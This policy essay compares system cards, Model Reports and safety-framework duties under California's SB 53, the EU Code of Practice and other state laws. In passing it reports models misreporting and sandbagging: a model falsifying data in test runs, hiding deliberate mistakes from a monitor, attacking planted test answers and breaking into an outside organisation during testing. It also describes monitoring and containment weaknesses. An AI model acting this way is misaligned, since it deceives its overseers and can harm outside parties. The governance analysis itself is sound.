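| California: summary of results | **Met.** Scores and warning levels, such as 55.8% against 31% in virology | **Met, briefly.** Findings on the same page |
| California: part played by outside evaluators | **Met.** Accounts of tests by Gray Swan, Irregular, Apollo and others | **Doubtful.** No mention of an independent review of Google's tests |
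| California: other steps under the framework | **Met.** Encryption, isolation and monitoring after the Critical rating | **Partly met.** Reference to a longer report on Gemini 3 Pro |
| EU: all four risks named in the Code | **Partly met.** No risk rating for manipulation | **Met, briefly.** Manipulation included |
| EU: detailed reasons for accepting the remaining risk | **Partly met.** Better results overall than GPT-5.6 Sol | **Absent.** One page for all five areas |
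| EU: all relevant results, with methods | **Partly met.** Attempts, settings and some human baselines | **Partly met.** Methods mostly in the Gemini 3 Pro report |
| EU: five random samples from each test | **Partly met.** Selected cases, such as the one involving Slack messages | **Absent.** No room on one page |
| EU: outside evaluators' access and reports | **Partly met.** Apollo's three days | **Doubtful.** No mention of an independent review |

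The entries marked "doubtful" are based on the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which found no mention of an independent review of Google's own safety tests. Outsiders may still have run separate tests, in which case Google would need to summarise their involvement to comply with California's law.

Google's card meets the requirements of California's law, SB 53, much better than its short length suggests, because the law sets no minimum length and a page can summarise five assessments. It is less clear whether the card can rely on a report about an earlier model. SB 53 allows the required information to be part of a larger document, but it doesn't mention references to another document. Google can easily defend a reference to an unchanged test method. An old result is harder to defend because it describes Gemini 3 Pro, not the model that Google was releasing.

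The Code explicitly lets a developer avoid repeating parts of an earlier risk assessment that are still appropriate. It also has a category for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To use that category, the developer has to explain in its Model Report how the new model meets the criteria, and cannot just refer to the old report.

The shorter card does better on only one clause, manipulation. The Code names manipulation as one of four risks, along with weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. A card's length is therefore a poor guide to whether it covers everything the law requires.

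OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra also fall short of the full justification that European rules require, because Astra's better overall results than GPT-5.6 Sol's don't explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The card does name some conditions that could change its conclusions, such as further uplift studies, which it warns might alter the biology rating.

Because of these gaps, the public cards from OpenAI and Google could not serve as Model Reports without additions. The gaps do not show that either company has broken the Code, since each could have sent the missing material to the AI Office in confidence.

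### A summary and the results behind it

OpenAI could accurately summarise its biology findings by writing that Astra scored above the warning level on three of the four main tests. Readers would need the scores to see that the result on one of the three, the test of tacit knowledge, depended on counting refusals as correct.

OpenAI published the score both ways, so readers of its system card can see that the result depended on refusals. The wording of California's law would probably have allowed the shorter version. A regulator with only that version could not tell that refusals mattered and would have no reason to ask about them.

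Officials must take even the scores partly on trust unless they have the questions, the model's answers and the grading rules. With these, they could regrade some answers and see whether the model refused because a question was dangerous or because it did not know the answer. The Code requires random samples, which allow a small version of this check.

Five samples can reveal a common error but will usually miss a rare one. If the grader got half the answers wrong, five random samples would have a 97% chance of including at least one mistake. If it got one in ten wrong, the chance would be 41%, and for one in a hundred, 5%. Rare misbehaviour is also easy to miss. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of Apollo's main task, so five random runs would have less than a 1% chance of including a case.

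The Code partly makes up for this by letting the AI Office ask for a larger sample. An official who wanted a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one answer in a hundred would need about 300 random answers. The developer must also keep a detailed description of its tests and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and must provide it on request.

Cal OES has no matching power to ask for the results behind a summary. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group wants stricter federal rules, but its point about verification is sound. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading summaries, yet the evidence that a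 summary is misleading will often be in the company's files.

European officials can ask for more, but they too start from what companies tell them. Three civil-society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament pointed out in an open letter that the strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

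In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) writes that developers choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Lena argues that companies don't have to disclose these choices as decisions, and that access to data would not solve this problem. The paper proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

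This understates what the Code requires of its signatories. They must explain how they decided to proceed and keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments for the AI Office. But they also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a Model Report could be complete and accurate and still show only that a company had met its own standard.

### What developers may black out

SB 53 lets developers redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. In the published document, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

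The redaction rules may have little effect on system cards. Because California asks for summaries, a developer can leave out most sensitive details instead of blacking them out. For example, a company that fully describes a virology test but blacks out the name of the virus must explain the redaction, while one that writes only that it tested the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses has no redaction to explain. A card with no redactions may therefore contain less information than one with several. The rules matter more for safety frameworks, which a large developer must publish in full.

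The EU's rules for the regulator's copy are much stricter. A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to the company. An American developer that had tested a model on classified nuclear information might have to rely on this exception. A signatory cannot withhold information from the AI Office just because it is a trade secret, and the AI Office must keep the report confidential.

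The public may see less under the EU's rules than under California's. The Code requires a public summary of the Model Report only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and never for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The developer may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A large developer in California has to publish its summaries for every new frontier model it deploys. Europeans can also read these summaries, because they are on the company's website.

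### The Model Reports filed so far

Very little is public about the Model Reports that developers have sent to the AI Office. There is no public register of them, and the Commission has not published an assessment of any individual report. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI described in July 2026 how its safety work aligns with the Code, but a company's public account does not replace the Model Report it owes the regulator.

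The AI Office's questions to developers give some indirect evidence. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

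Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described some of the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the companies but said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

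A complete Model Report should already describe the access that outside evaluators had. The Office may have asked about it anyway because it was writing to companies that had not signed the Code, wanted more detail than the companies' reports contained, or was checking whether practice had changed since a report arrived. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

By October, at least two signatories had received information requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their models hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews article, reported that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. The summary didn't identify the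 documents, so the judgment may not have concerned either company's system cards or Model Reports. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information. Most of the questions were about the incidents, but according to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Code lists this problem as an example of what belongs in a Model Report. OpenAI had already disclosed it in Astra's system card, but the Commission evidently wanted more information than the card contained.

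A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and faces a fine if it still doesn't answer. How well the Commission can use full Model Reports depends partly on having enough staff to read the samples and spot what is wrong with them. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, but still recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

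### Meta and the Code

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen still listed Meta as having declined to sign, and the company has not announced a change since.

Meta has not signed the Code, so it has no commitment to send the AI Office a Model Report when it releases a model, though GovAI notes that the Commission draws on the Code when judging a non-signatory's own way of complying. OpenAI and Google must include random samples of test outputs in their Model Reports, while the AI Office would have to request them from Meta.

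Meta's public report on Muse Spark covers three of the four risks the Code names. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests of the model for the fourth, manipulation, so an explanation of how Meta's measures compare with the Code's would have to account for that omission.

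## Whether developers follow the safety frameworks they publish

Since 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and summarise how they did so. Before then, the frameworks were voluntary commitments.

### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the protections it applies, its use of outside testers, the security of its model weights, and how it updates the framework. The developer decides what the framework says on each subject. For example, it must explain how it sets its thresholds, but it can set them wherever it likes.

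A company can violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework or by making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it does. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework. Suppose a framework requires outside testing before every release, and a company skips a test but announces that it took place. If its managers had good reason to think the test had happened, the exception may cover the announcement, but not the missing test.

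Legislators dropped the main tool for catching such failures, which was yearly outside audits. An earlier version of the bill would have required them from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own rules, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Late amendments also added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Without auditors, developers' conduct is largely checked against their frameworks by outsiders such as the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

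### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework not to release a model rated High without first putting safeguards in place. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first release it was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

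The dispute was about which safeguards the framework required. OpenAI had given the model safety training, monitored its use automatically and restricted access to its advanced capabilities. These safeguards mainly protect against people who misuse a model. The Midas Project alleged that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

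Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company read its framework as requiring the extra protections only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model.

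A regulator would have to agree with OpenAI about both the wording and the model to accept this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim that the wording was ambiguous. Mowshowitz and the safety researcher Steven Adler also rejected it, according to Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the model's long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and staff judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

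The timing also weakens OpenAI's case, because the company published its clarification with the model and outsiders could not challenge the narrower reading before the release. If the clarification changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it needs under the EU's Code of Practice. The company keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law, and says the two documents together describe what it does.

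This arrangement makes it less clear which promises are legally binding. If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that SB 53 required it to follow only the other document. The state could answer that OpenAI presents the two as a pair. Either way, OpenAI would have to be honest about whether it follows the Preparedness Framework, because the law also prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

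The newer framework covers cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines tiers from 1 to 3, with 3 the most dangerous, for every risk except manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better against influence operations than testing it beforehand.

On September 14, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, in particular by failing to publish a risk assessment for loss of control. OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

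OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, while the newer framework explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. This response doesn't explain the missing tiers.

Readers can infer some of them, because several definitions in the two frameworks nearly match.

| Risk in the newer framework | What OpenAI published for Astra | Tier a reader can infer |
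|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Weapons | High, not Critical, in biology and chemistry | Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | No rating | None defined |
| Loss of control | Below High in AI self-improvement; behaviour and monitoring tests | Unclear |

OpenAI's omission therefore looks mostly like a labelling problem for cyberattack and weapons, but it is harder to excuse for loss of control. The framework defines that risk to include self-improvement, but also a model deceiving people or evading its developer's control, and OpenAI gave no overall rating for the last two dangers.

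Whether this violates the framework depends on how firmly OpenAI committed itself. Forlini describes a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each category, but the framework's wording is looser. OpenAI writes that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory. It promises to document the results of its risk assessments and publish details, but does not expressly promise to publish a tier.

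The Midas Project's case is stronger under SB 53's clause on summarising risk assessments. OpenAI writes in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it did so for Astra, it had to publish a summary of the result; otherwise, it would have to explain why an assessment was not appropriate or practicable.

The behaviour tests in Astra's system card are extensive, and OpenAI's best answer is probably that they are that summary. But OpenAI doesn't use them to place Astra on the company's own scale. A Tier 2 model performs like a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many forms of detection, including monitors that read its reasoning. In OpenAI's sandbagging experiment, Astra hid most of its deliberate mistakes from a monitor. One experiment isn't enough to place Astra in Tier 2, but this result is close enough to part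 of the definition that OpenAI should have explained where on the scale it thought the model belonged.

### California's response

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has not announced a case under SB 53 over either allegation. In February, a representative of his office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By September, the office was investigating the Hugging Face intrusion and monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

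California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies" when testing models. The first page cites statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

Under those statutes, the state can try to show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading without first proving that the policies behind them were part of the company's official framework. SB 53 could still matter, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

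### Policies and compliance documents at other companies

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Gallagher writes that the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding protections to them. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

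The Midas Project's complaint about Google concerns the Frontier Safety Framework, in which Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

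Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been using the new model all along, but this has not been confirmed. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have followed its framework, but users had no published results to check.

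xAI wrote a much more precise rule in August 2025, before SB 53 was in force. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

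In its safety reports, Meta rates the remaining risk, for example as "moderate or lower" for Muse Spark 1.1. This ties the release decision to a risk level more directly than OpenAI's card for Astra does for loss of control, although Meta also decides for itself what counts as moderate.

### Following a vague rule

SB 53 does not define what it means to comply with a framework. OpenAI could argue that courts usually read penalty laws narrowly, and that a company should not pay a penalty for breaking a rule it reasonably understood differently. The state could borrow a principle from contract law, where courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. The state's argument seems better suited to safety frameworks because the developer writes the rule alone, can clarify it at any time, and gains from the ambiguity when it wants to release a model.

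It would be fair to judge a developer by how an informed outsider would have understood its framework before the release. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex looks weak by that standard, because it relied on a condition that several people familiar with the framework did not find in it. The dispute over risk tiers is more evenly balanced, since anyone reading the newer framework in May could have seen the words "where appropriate and practicable".

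Precise wording prevents only some disputes over whether a developer followed its framework. xAI set a numerical limit on lying, so the dispute became about which models the limit covered. In Google's case, the dispute was over which model was running.

A company may also control when a rule starts to apply. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that an OpenAI model in internal use seemed to meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, a rating that calls for safeguards before development continues. OpenAI first gave a model that rating in September, when it released Astra. OpenAI may have owed the safeguards in July if the duty begins when a model has the abilities that define Critical. But if the duty begins with the formal rating, a company can delay it by waiting to assign the rating.

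A vague enough rule may be almost impossible to break. A developer that promises to "consider" outside testing has kept its word if it considers testing and decides against it. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. Until the state asks for more detail, the law gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

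### Weakening a framework before a release

A developer can lawfully weaken its safety framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, after a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need approval for the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

The 30-day period leaves open whether a developer can follow a revised framework before publishing it. Suppose a company drops a required test on March 1, releases a model without it on March 2, and publishes the revised framework on March 30. The company could argue that it followed the rules in force on the day of release and published them on time. The state could reply that the old version still applied because a developer must follow the framework the public can see. The state's reading fits the purpose of the law better,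 because otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by saying it had already changed the rule in private.

A company can avoid this risk by publishing a weaker framework before it releases the model, even on the same day, provided that it justifies the change, still covers all ten subjects and describes its conduct truthfully.

OpenAI's framework requires staff to present material updates to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. It describes this as oversight but does not expressly give either body a veto. Because the procedure is part of the framework, OpenAI could violate SB 53 by skipping it.

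In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. This was the most prominent recent change to a developer's safety policy. SB 53's rules on changing a framework probably did not apply, because Anthropic had written a separate document for that law.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put enormous pressure on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because the company would otherwise face a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. His explanation is a serious argument for letting developers revise their rules, since a promise that is too damaging to keep can distort the tests meant to trigger it. Gallagher instead concludes that the policy failed because it bound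 only Anthropic, and that companies left to write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that AI changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. That is a good reason to let companies revise their frameworks often, but a much weaker reason to let them do so just before a release, when they have the most to gain from a lower standard. A waiting period between publishing a weaker framework and releasing a model under it would keep most of the flexibility, but SB 53 does not require one.

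## Reporting on models used only inside the company

A transparency report is due when a developer releases a model, so a model used only inside the company never requires one. Even when a model is released, the company's staff may have relied on it for weeks or months beforehand. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of this internal use. Anthropic wrote that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of the model's development, and reported that it made them four times as productive on average. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding model, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases.

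The harm can also come before release. If a model that does AI research pursued goals its developer did not intend, it could tamper with safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Thieves could steal a model whose abilities no outsider has assessed, and a few insiders could misuse it. A system card published at release comes too late to warn anyone about these risks. It also describes the released model, and the company may have used a different model internally to help build it.

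### What counts as internal use

Internal use is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. SB 53 imposes a separate reporting duty for internal use but does not define the term. The ordinary meaning of "internal use" would also cover staff using a model that customers already have.

Researchers differ on which models count as internal. Several earlier papers count only systems available exclusively to their developer. Charnock and colleagues count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", even if the public can use it too. These tasks shape the company's AI research, development or core infrastructure, and include writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models.

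| Case | Ordinary meaning of "internal use" | Exclusive to the developer | Used for privileged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model still in training runs code as an exercise | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| A staff-only assistant drafts emails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff do research with a model that a partner is also testing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staff write training code with a publicly available model | Yes | No | Yes |

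Models still in training are the hardest case. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's development, storage, use and deployment separately, but its filing duty mentions only internal use. A company could therefore argue that a model being trained on coding problems is under development and not yet in use. That argument would be weak if the model were fixing faults in the company's real software, because the company would already be using its work. It would be stronger if the model were being tested, as OpenAI's models were when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

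The computing threshold may also exclude a model that is still being trained, even if it can already write and run code. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a half-trained model may not have reached that figure.

When a developer shares a model with a partner mainly for evaluation, no transparency report is due because the sharing is not a deployment. It is also unclear whether the partner's tests count as the developer's internal use, so the developer might have to report only on what its own staff do with the model.

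The privileged-tasks definition works well for deciding which models need supervision, since a coding agent that can change the training pipeline needs it whether or not customers can buy the agent. The definition is less suitable for theft, because an unreleased model is worth stealing even if staff use it only to write emails. Charnock and colleagues treat unreleased models as a related but separate problem, and a regulator would need to know about both.

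### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 requires every large developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells Cal OES in writing that it has chosen another reasonable schedule. The clause, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, does not require Cal OES to agree to that schedule.

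The word "any" matters because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The duty to make one comes from the company's safety framework, which must describe how the company assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company that commits in its framework to an assessment before every major internal launch breaks the law if it skips one, but a company that commits to one assessment a year could have nothing new to report in three of its four quarterly filings.

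The framework must also cover how the company reviews its assessments and protections when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". The law does not specify how much use counts as extensive. A trial by ten engineers probably wouldn't qualify, but if they had access to the training pipeline, it could expose the company to more risk than a thousand employees drafting emails.

The law also does not list what a summary must contain. A company could describe the model, the tasks staff give it, the tests and the remaining risk, or write a few sentences concluding that the risk is acceptable. Cal OES would find it hard to compare summaries from two companies that had made different choices.

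Legislators had considered making these assessments public. To address opponents' concerns, they removed internal models from the public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

A developer that followed the default schedule from January 1, 2026 would have had to submit its third summary by about October 1. The state doesn't have to tell the public whether it received that summary, since public-records law doesn't cover the summaries and Cal OES doesn't have to count them in its yearly report.

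The public could learn of a missing or inadequate filing if the Attorney General sued over it. A company could also publish its own summaries, since SB 53 makes only the state's copy confidential. Otherwise, the best public guide to the filings is each company's safety framework, which describes what the assessments should cover but not their results.

### The duty in New York, Illinois and the EU

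New York and Illinois will require the same quarterly summaries from January 1, 2027, and both give the state more control over them. A developer that wants a different schedule needs approval from New York's AI office under the New York State Senate bill, and from the state emergency agency under the Illinois General Assembly text. A company that chose to file yearly in California would therefore still have to file quarterly in the other two states unless their officials agreed to a change.

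In Illinois, the yearly outside audits that start in 2028 will cover this duty and the rest of its section. An auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include the full assessment behind a summary. In New York, the AI office could use its rulemaking power to specify what a summary must contain. Both states can include anything they consider relevant to frontier safety in their yearly public reports, so they could describe internal use in general terms without naming a company.

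The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about what a report must contain. As Charnock and colleagues note, a Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". These uses are among the privileged tasks that worry researchers most, and a California summary might not mention them.

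But the Model Report is tied to release. Suppose staff start using a model in January and the company releases it in Europe in June. On the default schedule, Cal OES should receive a summary of any assessment of that internal use by April, while the AI Office would normally get its description in June. If the company decided in May to use the model only internally, there would be no release to trigger a Model Report. The Code's duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life cycle, so officials could learn of a problem earlier, but only after something had gone wrong.

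Quarterly filing also leaves a gap. If staff start using a model the day after a filing, the next summary could be three months away, and the company may have released the model by then. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or whenever a developer's internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. They acknowledge that this depends on companies noticing and admitting that a change is significant, and that frequent changes could lead to rushed reports.

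### What researchers want companies to disclose

Charnock and colleagues proposed 15 questions, in four categories, that such a report should answer. They based the questions on studies of internal deployment and automated AI research, and on what developers already include in their system cards. They also considered how the answers could harm a company or make its models less secure.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main risks of disclosure |
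|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of computing used to run internal models | Competitors could learn about a new training run or speed up their own research |
| Usage | Tasks given to models; how long models work without human steering; share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews | Competitors could copy working methods; weak oversight could attract scrutiny |
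| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other protections; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Attackers or a misaligned model could use the details to avoid detection |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Companies could avoid looking closely at their own practices |

To address most of these risks, they propose publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. This protects trade secrets and descriptions of monitoring systems well. It does less to overcome a company's reluctance to look for problems, because an unfavourable finding can cause trouble with a regulator even if the public never sees it.

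If companies won't answer all 15 questions, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four: which worrying behaviours a company monitors and how it would respond; how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models; what protections apply; and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

The last question may be the most useful to a regulator because its answer is a number that officials can track over time. If experts reviewed 90% of changes in one quarter and 40% two quarters later, the company would have handed much of its oversight to machines, regardless of its models' benchmark scores. The percentage would still need context, since an expert who approves hundreds of changes a day may catch very few problems. Charnock and colleagues expect reporting the figure to add little burden, but suggest it may belong in the private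 filings because it could reveal gaps in oversight.

The researchers found that developers already publish some of this information, but no standard procedure exists for reporting on internal models. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for misalignment and how employees can raise concerns. Anthropic has committed to central logs that reveal worrying behaviour and security threats. Developers also commonly publish scores on tests of research and software engineering when they release a model. These examples show that disclosure is feasible, but the researchers did not score each company against the 15 questions, so the paper cannot show how common each kind of disclosure is.

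Verification is the proposal's weakest part. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to mislead, because their reports create a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. But someone must first discover that the claim is false. Customers and independent researchers can test a public model and contradict its developer, while almost everyone who could do this for an internal model works for the company.

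System cards are a convenient place for this information, but companies publish them only when they release a model, and the cards can omit work that did not contribute to that model. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate, regular report covering all internal use.

### What developers publish voluntarily

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires them to cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published reports in February and August 2026, and an update on Mythos Preview in April. In the update, it disclosed that it had allowed 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before wide internal use. Because Anthropic gave the length of time, readers can judge whether it was enough.

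Anthropic writes these reports itself, but it has let METR check parts of its work. For a report on sabotage risk, it shared existing internal documents and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company did not know about and so could not have reported itself.

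For its frontier risk report, published in May 2026, METR examined the strongest models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Charnock and colleagues call the report the first cross-company assessment of risk from internal deployment. An outside evaluator that sees several companies can notice when one has weaker protections than the rest, which is difficult for a state office reading short summaries in different formats. But the report covers only February and March, and METR could assess only companies that agreed to take part.

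OpenAI has focused on the decisions that let a model move from one stage to the next. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company did not plan to release it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI models can gain new abilities unpredictably, which makes such an argument harder to construct than one for an aircraft.

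By November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. Research models stay in closed environments with no live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before staff use it, then monitors the model's behaviour closely.

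The review before staff use is much better timed than a system card, because the company can still keep the model away from its own code and research. Its value as public evidence depends on what OpenAI discloses about individual decisions. Outsiders would learn more about the standard from a disclosure that a model had failed the review and gone back for more training than from a general description of the procedure.

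SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers these voluntary publications. A company that exaggerates its internal monitoring could break the law even though nothing required it to describe the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues suggest that large developers could publish more with little extra work by removing the sensitive details from the confidential summaries they already have to write for the states and releasing the rest.

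## Reporting incidents that happen during testing

A safety test can cause real harm if the model gets out of the test environment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that this had happened to them. None of these events triggered California's reporting duty, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Bad results, near misses and incidents

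A bad test result shows, under conditions the testers control, that a model can do or tends to do something dangerous. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked answers that OpenAI had planted in its own test software. The attack did no damage and taught OpenAI something useful. In a near miss, a protection fails but nobody outside the company is harmed. An incident causes real harm, such as a break-in at another company.

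Much the same model behavior can cause a bad test result, a near miss or an incident, depending on where the model acts and who is harmed. A developer can describe a bad result in its next system card, but officials may need to hear about an incident while they can still limit the damage. Near misses are harder to deal with because they do no damage but can signal that an incident is coming.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

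The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't use these three terms. It requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines in four clauses.

| Clause | What has to happen | Must someone die or suffer injury? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them | Yes |
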